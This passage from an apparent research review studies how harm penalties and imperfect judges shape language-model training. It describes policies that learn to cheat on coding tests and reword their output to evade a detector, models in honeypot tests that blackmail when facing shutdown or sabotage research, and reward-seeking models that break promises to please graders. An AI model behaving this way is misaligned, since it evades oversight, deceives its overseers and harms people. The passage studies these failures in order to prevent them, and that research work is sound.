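After training, the classifier detects harm in about 1% of rollouts in both cases, so its verdicts can't distinguish them. Total harm falls from 10% to 1.5% in one case and 4.2% in the other, so a safety benchmark might show an improvement in either.

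### Training against an imperfect judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against small reward models and used a larger one in place of human judgement. As training went on, the larger model's score first rose and then fell, which they called over-optimisation. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

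*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed.

Giving the reward model more training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain. The gain is roughly proportional to

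$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises $\log M$ from 11.5 to 13.8, which increases the possible gain by only about 10%. The formula closely fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, though these concerned general preferences and not harm.

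In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how a judge's error rate changes during training. Small policies wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a second language model judged whether each solution was right without seeing the correct answers. The reward came from the judge's probability of "yes", and training used no KL regularisation. The table gives results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The judge's threshold for accepting an answer stayed fixed throughout.

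| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 43% | 99% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33%, 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 33%, 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33%, 33% |

Even the best judge accepted nearly three times as many wrong answers after training as before. In one solution it accepted from a larger policy, every step was correct except the last addition. Across 12 policy-judge pairs, judges that were more accurate at the start generally accepted fewer wrong answers after training.

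Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy, so its lack of progress in the main runs was due to the judges. The smaller policy made no clear gain, so we can learn little from its flat accuracy under the best judge, but its sharp drops under the weakest judges are real damage.

### A safety judge's blind spot

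Lee and colleagues examined the same problem for harm. Their main judge, Jev, is a commercial model that answers fixed questions with a probability instead of text. Such judges are cheap, so developers can use one for most verdicts and send only the uncertain ones to a more expensive judge. Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 test items. The judge's blind spot consists of harmful responses that Jev gives a probability of harm below about 0.07, because these pass without a second check.

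Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses in a human-labelled test set, or 11.2%. It never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, confidently passed about the same share of harmful responses when they sent the same proportion of responses for a second check. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev passed, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about 3 of them.

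*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao, 2026) found a similar overlap when models graded text against written criteria. Language-model judges repeated more than 85% of the most confident errors made by Jev and a comparable model. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated about half. A second judge may therefore help less than its accuracy suggests.

A newer version of the judge, Jev, still had 29 confident misses. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but would have sent 63% of all responses to the second judge instead of 19%.

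### Concentration and escape

Lee and colleagues then trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO. On harmful prompts, the main reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. On the other prompts, Jev's probability that the response was a refusal reduced the reward, to discourage over-refusal. Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also judged the rollouts, but only for measurement.

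Lee and colleagues tracked missed harm with two measures:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{harmful responses confidently passed}}{\text{all harmful responses}}$$

$$\text{amount} = \frac{\text{harmful responses confidently passed}}{\text{all responses to harmful prompts}}$$

They compared the first 50 steps of each run with the last 150. They call the result concentration if the share rises while the amount falls, meaning that the remaining harm collects in the blind spot but there is less of it. They call it escape if the amount rises by a statistically significant margin. In the invented example above, the first result of training is concentration and the second is escape.

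The table gives the Llama results according to Qwen3Guard, with each pair showing the early and late values.

| Reward and run | All harmful responses | Share confidently passed | Amount confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, first run | 10.3%, 3.0% | 14.3%, 18.1% | 1.48%, 0.54% |
| Jev's probability, second run | 13.9%, 4.0% | 12.5%, 32.1% | 1.74%, 1.30% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict, first run | 17.1%, 16.5% | 14.1%, 23.9% | 2.41%, 3.93% |
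| Jev's yes/no verdict, second run | 19.5%, 12.4% | 10.3%, 30.2% | 2.00%, 3.74% |
| WildGuard's probability, first run | 8.8%, 0.4% | 3.1%, 55.2% | 0.27%, 0.21% |
| WildGuard's probability, second run | 10.1%, 0.6% | 1.5%, 33.0% | 0.16%, 0.21% |

With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount fell in all 11 runs, which covered both chat models, two versions of Jev and several training settings. Seven of the falls were statistically significant. The share rose in most runs, so the usual result was concentration. As measured by gpt-oss, the amount fell in 10 of the 11 runs.

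The yes/no reward came from the same judge but was 1 if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, which counts as escape. Yet the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the training had worked. A second benchmark, StrongREJECT, showed a slight sign of the problem, as its harm score rose from 0.018 to 0.021 and 0.022. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robot training, where overall task success rose while one kind of failure became more common.

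The difference probably arises because rounding the probability hides small variations between responses. Suppose a group contains seven refusals, to which Jev gives a 0.1% probability of harm, and one harmful answer, to which it mistakenly gives 5%. With the probability reward, the refusals earn 0.999 and the harmful answer earns 0.95. GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation, so the harmful answer's advantage is −2.65, which strongly discourages it. With the yes/no reward, all eight responses earn 1, so the group contributes nothing to training.

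In the Llama runs with the yes/no reward, all eight responses got the same reward in 92% of the groups on harmful prompts, compared with 70–75% with the probability reward. In the other yes/no groups, Jev flags only some of the responses, and a harmful answer it misses scores above the group's average, so training makes that answer more likely. The probability reward has the same problem in groups where only some responses are flagged, but groups with no flagged responses can offset it.

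This explanation fits the Llama results but needs more evidence. Lee and colleagues didn't try Jev's yes/no reward on Qwen. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the yes/no verdicts instead, the amount rose on Llama and fell on Qwen, but none of these changes was significant. With Jev's yes/no reward, the increase on Llama was statistically significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, about a tenth of the harmful prompts, where the amount rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points. On the others it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, which was not significant. Lee and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and the change on the health prompts was not significant when measured with gpt-oss.

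The two measuring models disagreed about the runs trained with WildGuard's probability reward. Qwen3Guard detected little harm of any kind by the end and almost no change in the amount that WildGuard confidently passed. According to gpt-oss, this amount rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other, though only the first rise was significant. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 responses behind most of the increase as unsafe. StrongREJECT scores also ended above the original model's in both runs. A developer who used Qwen3Guard alone would have missed a possible case of escape.

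### How much of the missed harm was real

Human annotators labelled far fewer of these missed responses harmful than the measuring models did. Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two runs that used Jev's probability. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of those 60 (confidence interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Lee and colleagues estimate that the measuring models overstate confidently passed harm seven- to ninefold. Correcting for this would lower the measured rate in the audited runs from about 1% to around 0.1%.

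The annotators also disagreed often, with an agreement score of only 0.21, where 0 is chance. In the whole sample, ten confidently passed responses had a final label of "harmful", but the annotators never both gave that label to the same one. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of the ten, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, flagged only one. This may mean that language models, including the most capable, miss the same kinds of harm, or that many of the ten were borderline cases on which reasonable people differ.

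The audit covers only the end of training, so it can't confirm that the amount fell. It also doesn't cover the yes/no or WildGuard runs, so no human has checked the evidence for escape.

### The cost to helpfulness

Rewarding low harm and few refusals was not enough to keep the answers useful. With Jev's probability alone, the two Llama models won 23% and 34% of comparisons with the original model on ordinary instructions. Adding a helpfulness score on the harmless prompts raised these rates to 59% and 53%. The same change raised Qwen's win rates from 17% and 20% to 44% and 47%, but Qwen still did worse than the original model. A language model judged these comparisons, and Lee and colleagues didn't check its judgements against people's.

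Over-refusal remained unpredictable. The original Qwen model refused 18% of the harder OR-Bench prompts, while two runs with the helpfulness score, identical except for the random seed, refused 70% and 27%. On Llama, sending the responses Jev was uncertain about to GPT-4o-mini raised refusals from 26% to 50% and from 16% to 39%, without clearly improving safety. In the human-labelled sample, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless responses that Jev was uncertain about.

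Lee and colleagues trained only two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger models would show the same pattern. They updated only a small set of added weights and ran each main setting twice. Results also varied within runs. In one Llama run with Jev's probability, the HarmBench success rate was 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. The only rule they fixed in advance was the one for choosing the confidence threshold, and they based their criteria for concentration and escape on the results. Still, the two measures distinguish outcomes that a falling benchmark score would not reveal.

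### Surface patterns and behaviour

A policy can more easily evade a classifier that relies on features the misbehaviour doesn't require. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties based on different features of the same misbehaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and rewarded it for passing the visible tests. They told the model that printing the expected outputs counted as success, so it learned to cheat this way instead of writing general solutions. With neutral instructions, cheating occurred in only 0.9% of attempts.

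The reward was $R-\lambda\psi$, where $R$ is 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is a monitor's score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions to new problems were cheats. The main monitor was a small classifier applied to the model's internal states as it writes code. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, its penalty cut cheating to 1–5% of passing solutions. Honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. The effect was much the same in a larger model, Qwen3-14B.

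Weaker penalties failed even though the monitor detected the cheating. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, 81% of passing solutions were cheats in runs that included problems with faulty tests, which no honest solution could pass. Cheating solutions had an average monitor score of 0.88, so their average reward was 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for a failed attempt. With $\lambda$ at 1, the cheating rate was 30% over the first 120 steps, and cheating eventually disappeared in the runs that continued longer.

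Jiang and colleagues also tried a penalty based on a detector that weighted each word by how distinctive it was. On fixed data, the detector scored a cheating solution higher than an honest solution to the same problem about 95% of the time. The penalty held cheating to 5.6% of passing training rollouts between steps 21 and 120, but over the next 120 steps cheating returned to 46% of them.

By then the detector ranked cheating solutions above honest ones only 14% of the time, far worse than chance. It gave 339 of the 344 remaining cheats a score below 0.5, while the internal-state monitor, which had no role in this penalty, still flagged 96% of them. The policy had kept cheating but changed the wording that the detector relied on. The remaining cheats came mostly from a few runs, so this failure does not always occur.

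Another penalty worked without reading internal states. It used 22 simple features of the code, including whether the expected outputs appeared in it literally, and only 1.2% of passing solutions between steps 140 and 240 were cheats. A program that just prints the expected answers has to contain them in some form, so the policy can't easily remove this evidence while still cheating this way. Harmful text often lacks such a reliable sign, since a threat, for example, can be written in ordinary words.

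The monitor's training labels also mattered. Jiang and colleagues labelled every attempt to cheat as cheating, including attempts that failed the tests. When they labelled only successful attempts as cheating, in a setting where the model could edit the tests, most detectors ranked cheating attempts below honest work more often than above it. A penalty based on such a detector would leave many failed attempts unpunished, even though they show the same behaviour as successful ones.

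False alarms caused a different failure in long runs. One alternative monitor read the model's internal states after the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully. Late in the first 120 steps, with $\lambda$ at 10, this monitor's penalty took an average of 1.99 points from honest passing solutions, more than the 1 point they earned for passing. By step 360, 90% of attempts contained no solution. Cheating had also disappeared, so the run would have looked successful from the cheating rate alone. This collapse did not happen when the monitor was trained on better labels.

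These results come from runs of at most 360 steps, and a policy that is more capable or trained for longer might still evade the internal-state monitor. It is also uncertain whether the monitor would work in other settings. In a different coding test, one version of it ranked cheating solutions above honest ones only 63% of the time.

### Adding penalties during training

Instead of relying on a fixed classifier, developers can look for new patterns while the policy trains and penalise them as they appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use the reward

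$$r_t = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, $B_t$ is the list of penalties active at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if a response shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise. In the experiments $\lambda$ was 0.5, so a response that showed three listed behaviours lost 1.5 points.

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores. It looks for flaws in the responses that the reward model favours, because training is making those responses more common. If it finds the same flaw in responses to at least two prompts, it writes a short description of the flaw. A second check discards the description if an existing penalty covers the flaw. A smaller model then checks every new rollout against the full list of penalties. A penalty is removed once no sampled rollout triggers it.

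Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counselling conversations and short stories, training a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for stories.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score during training | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
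| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, the usual sign of over-optimisation. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The evolving penalties reduced this repetition and kept training useful for longer. The language model that proposed the penalties also scored the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method, but two other judges found the same pattern in the counselling conversations.

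The researchers then tried to repair the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 examples of the exploited patterns to its roughly 30,000 original training examples. They trained a new policy against the new reward model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the patterns the policy exploited were new. On fixed test data, the old and new reward models were almost equally accurate, at 78.5% and 78.6%.

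Evolving penalties can't prevent a behaviour that hasn't yet appeared, and they are unlikely to find a rare one. If one rollout in 1,000 shows a harmful behaviour, a random sample of 32 has about a 0.05% chance of containing it at least twice, which rises to about 2% over the 40 checks in a 200-step run. The model that reads the rollouts must also recognise the behaviour as a flaw, which is doubtful for the kinds of harm that different language models all tend to miss. Baldo and colleagues targeted poor writing and counselling style, so their results don't show how well the method would find harmful content.

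## How far a penalty carries beyond its training cases

A harm penalty acts directly only on outputs that appear during training and that a classifier flags. Users will send requests that don't closely resemble any training prompt, so much of the penalty's value depends on how the model behaves in unfamiliar cases. Suppose a developer penalises a chat model for explaining how to blackmail a colleague. The effect might transfer to new wording, so that the model also refuses when a user describes the same plan without the word "blackmail". It might transfer to new settings, so that the model refuses a user who asks in Hindi, or doesn't blackmail anyone itself when it works as an agent with access to a company's email. It might even transfer to a different harm and make the model less likely to sabotage a competitor's research.

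Penalties often carry over to new wording, but less reliably to new settings. Most of the evidence on whether they carry over to different harms comes from other kinds of safety training.

### New wording

Training with Quark made GPT-2 less toxic on story prompts from outside the training data, by at least as much as on prompts like those it was trained on. When Ren and Sutherland used DPO to make rejected answers less likely, rephrasings of those answers that had never appeared in training also became less likely, presumably because both depend on many of the same weights.

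This kind of transfer fails when the policy has learned to respond to the wording instead of the harm, as o3 did with questions about igniting pyrotechnics. The policy can also change its own wording, as when the model that Jiang and colleagues penalised with a word-based detector learned to cheat in different words.

A good test of whether the penalty transfers to new wording keeps the harm the same and changes the features the classifier relies on. Fresh prompts from the same source as the training prompts are a much weaker test, because they usually share those features.

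### From chat to tools

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the safety training of Claude 4, a family of models from Anthropic, did not carry over to a new setting. They used tests called honeypots, in which the model works as an agent in a fictional organisation and comes across an unethical way to achieve its goal. In one, the model learns that it is about to be shut down and finds emails about an affair that it could use for blackmail. In others, it has the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude 4 sometimes took these opportunities.

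The researchers considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, training for other abilities might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of conversations without tool use, which had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat.

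This account is supported by a version of the research sabotage test in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a random name. The researchers suggest that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it by acting as a fictional AI might. If so, safety training would have improved the behaviour of a character called Claude more than that of AI characters in general. This can't be the whole explanation, because misbehaviour was still quite common under the name Claude.

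The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Further reinforcement learning reduced misbehaviour, which would be surprising if the original training had been causing it. But those runs used only environments that target harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about the effect of training on mathematics or programming.

A small change to the training cases narrowed the gap. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation) to environments in which a user makes a harmful request. They left the user's message unchanged, and the tools were useless for answering it. Reinforcement learning improved the honeypot results faster when the training mix included these environments. The gain was small but significant. This is the study's closest experiment to a harm penalty, because the model learned from rewards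 on harmful requests. It suggests that a policy can learn to avoid harm in prompts that look like a chat but not in others, and that varying the format of the training prompts partly corrects this.

A penalty can also miss harmful text in another language. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, Qwen3Guard missed far more hateful statements in Hindi written in Latin script than in English. A penalty based on this classifier would rarely apply to such statements in Hindi, so Hindi-speaking users would depend mostly on what the policy had learned from penalties in English. The developer couldn't use the same classifier to check whether this transfer had worked, because it would miss the same text.

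### Training on cases like the test

The obvious way to fix a model that fails a test is to train it on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas resembling the honeypots, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests.

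| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset had surprisingly little effect, given that all of its roughly 10,000 examples showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation. The researchers produced the better answers in the next two rows by adding instructions to the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the old ones had ignored the unethical option.

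In the advice dataset, the user faces a dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant only gives advice, in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. These conversations involve no tools and no threat to the AI itself, yet training on them matched the result of the largest honeypot dataset with one twenty-eighth of the tokens.

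The two approaches differed more on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct than the honeypots. Training on the dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment, and the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in many other ways.

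Training on cases like the test also improves the test score while much of the problem remains, so the developer loses a way of detecting it. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one jailbreak, but object to it when the test case is a symptom of a broader problem.

Being unlike the test was not enough to make the advice data work. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, nearly as high as without any training. Leaving out a similar step that improved the users' questions gave a rate of only 2%, an increase within the margin of error. The quality of the assistant's explanation therefore mattered far more than the quality of the question.

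These results come mostly from supervised fine-tuning on good examples, so they apply only indirectly to penalties. The researchers mention that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects, but they give no figures. If the account is right, a harm penalty is weak because it gives training a single number for each output, with no reason attached. The good examples provided more information than that, yet they lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. However, a penalty acts on the model's own mistakes, which fixed examples may not cover.

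### What the model learned earlier

If a model falls back on its earlier training wherever safety training has a gap, changing the earlier training should change how it behaves in those gaps. Developers can do this by training the model on specially written documents before they teach it to act as an assistant. This step is usually called midtraining when it comes between pretraining and the later stages.

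Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large, carefully built set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning for harmlessness on four versions of a smaller model, three of which had already been trained on constitutional documents. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth throughout the run.

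OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained the first on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs choose the aligned action in a dilemma. They trained the second on the same number of documents in which the AIs choose the misaligned action, and the third skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason, using supervised examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. None received safety training. The three models had similar general abilities at the end.

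The effect of the documents depended on how closely the test resembled them:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the version trained on aligned documents did best and the version trained on misaligned documents did worst. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from a textbook, which were slightly less like the training documents.
- On seven chat tests, including tests of deception and of compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, the two versions mostly scored about the same. The aligned documents led to better behaviour on a blackmail test, but the misaligned ones led to better behaviour on a test of concern for human well-being.
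- On agent tests, which measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks, the average scores of all three versions were statistically indistinguishable.

Models trained on either kind of document had chat scores at least as high as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may have mattered more than which action the fictional AIs chose. The documents might also have made the models better at recognising tests without making them behave better elsewhere, a possibility the experiment did not control for.

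The two studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. Anthropic's documents described its own model's intended character and gave reasons for good behaviour, while OpenAI's were scenarios from earlier research. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its experiment can't show whether documents change what a model learns from a later harm penalty.

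In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave, before giving them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed. So the same penalty on the same outputs could teach one model a narrow rule and another a broad one, depending on their earlier training. Training on the spec documents first also substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents.

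### From one harm to another

Training a model on one kind of misbehaviour can lead to other kinds, which suggests that different harms have something in common inside the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave more on unrelated prompts. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists deception, cyberattacks and sabotage of research among the possible results of reward hacking.

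If cheating on tests teaches a model to deceive people, a penalty that stops the cheating early could also prevent the deception, even if the penalty's training cases cover only cheating. But a penalty that begins after the model has learned to deceive may remove only the cheating. Any cheating that the classifier misses also still earns full reward, so it could keep teaching the model to deceive while the measured rate of cheating falls.

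Højmark and colleagues connect the spread to a change in the model's goals. Training on hacks may teach the model to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly. A harm penalty could have the same effect, because a model can satisfy it either by avoiding harm or by avoiding whatever it expects the grader to penalise.

### Pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader here is any automated process that scores or monitors the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

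The researchers conveyed the grader's preferences to the model through synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if the grader really had those preferences. They didn't put the preferences in the prompt, because capable models may disbelieve such statements or recognise them as a test. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so that the model could not just copy the behaviour.

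The early experiments had a flaw. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain programming style, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that follows its grader's supposed preference might similarly be assuming that users share it. The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model reads that the grader G prefers feature $f$ and that another authority D, such as users or the developer, prefers the opposite, written $\neg f$. A second copy reads the reverse. The measure is

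$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is the share of outputs with the feature. In most of the experiments, the feature was a neutral choice in Python, such as double or single quotation marks. If the copy whose grader supposedly likes double quotes uses them in 70% of programs and the other copy in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of documents, half for each authority.

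To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, also describes tests on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in the gpt-oss-120b version. It rose much less in the Kimi K2.5 version, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

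The main experiment used checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more often than earlier ones. The gaps between the other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. Training therefore made the model more responsive to the grader specifically rather than to authority in general.

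The researchers then tested honesty instead of programming style. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task completed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

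| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late one. The choice was often explicit in the late checkpoint's written reasoning. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

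Without any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did with documents describing a grader that rewarded completion. Its honesty in the other condition was therefore a response to the documents, and it went against what the leadership supposedly wanted. Part of that response may have a simpler cause, because the early checkpoint became more honest with either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty make honesty more prominent in general, but this effect can't explain the much larger gap between the two conditions at the late checkpoint.

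### What a reward-seeking policy would learn from a penalty

For a reward-seeking model, a harm penalty is evidence about the grader. The model may learn that graders penalise giving blackmail instructions in conversations, with no other change to its aims. It would then avoid the harm in new cases to the extent that it expected the same grader there. It would often still avoid the harm when a request was reworded, because it would expect the same score. The penalty could have much less effect on agentic tasks if the model believed that graders score those only on completion.

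Reward-seeking might explain why training on cases like the test improved the honeypot scores but not the separate audits, though Kutasov and colleagues did not test for it. Their own explanation, that training leaves a gap, which the model fills from pretraining, also fits those results. Changing the model's beliefs about its grader could help distinguish the two explanations, because this should have a large effect on its behaviour in the gap if the model is seeking reward, but little effect if it is drawing on pretraining.

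Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work by Schoen and colleagues as preliminary support for their account. In that work, training against covert misconduct carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

Adding more varied cases, the usual remedy for narrow learning, may not help against reward-seeking. Whenever the grader is right, a model that pleases the grader and a model that avoids harm both earn full reward, so training doesn't favour either. They behave differently only when the grader is wrong, and in those cases training favours the model that pleases the grader.

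This is still a hypothesis about harm penalties. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty strengthens or weakens reward-seeking. It measured behaviour almost entirely in programming tasks, where reinforcement learning is intense and the prompts contain many clues about grading. The researchers matched the documents for the two authorities in length, number and tone, but they may have missed some other difference.

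In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) independently tried to reproduce the finding in Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model reward-seeking, at least in a form this method can detect. The result doesn't show whether o3 differs because of its size, the amount of its training or the kinds of task it trained on.

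### Why some traits spread

A more general account would predict which traits a given training run makes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes the pressures that training puts on a trait as measurable quantities, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several models and training pipelines.

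A simple version of such a pressure follows from the formula for the best policy under KL regularisation, in which each output's probability is reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts on a prompt that show some trait, and let $s = 1/\beta$ measure how strongly the reward reweights the original model. Then

$$\frac{dq}{ds} = q(1-q)\left(\bar R_{\text{with}} - \bar R_{\text{without}}\right)$$

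where the two $\bar R$ terms are the average rewards of rollouts with and without the trait. The trait spreads if rollouts that show it earn more, whether or not it is the reason they earn more. It also spreads slowly while it is rare. With the same difference in reward, a trait found in half of the rollouts grows about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them. This is one way in which earlier training could affect what a penalty teaches, because it determines which traits are common enough for the reward to act on.

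When the same weights control a trait in many kinds of task, the training pressure towards that trait depends roughly on the average difference it makes to reward across those tasks. Suppose a narrow trick earns 0.5 extra points in one kind of task and nothing in nine others, while working out what the grader wants earns 0.1 extra points in all ten. If training covers only the first kind of task, the pressure towards the trick is five times as strong as the pressure towards the general strategy. If training covers all ten equally, the trick's average advantage is only 0.05, half that of the general strategy. For a fixed amount of compute, more varied training should therefore favour strategies that work across environments. Højmark and colleagues similarly expect continued reinforcement learning to make models rely more on tracking the grader's preferences, because this strategy scores well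 in many environments.

This is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that more varied safety training carries over better, because avoiding harm for its own sake is also a general strategy and could also earn 0.1 points extra in all ten tasks. Variety weakens narrow habits, but the grader's errors could determine which general strategy replaces them. If the grader gives a harmful output one point more than a harmless one in one case out of fifty, the strategy of pleasing the grader earns 0.02 points more on average than avoiding harm does. Every kind of harm that the classifier reliably misses adds to that advantage, so a more accurate classifier may improve the policy's behaviour in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones.

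## When a penalty removes misbehaviour and when it favours concealment

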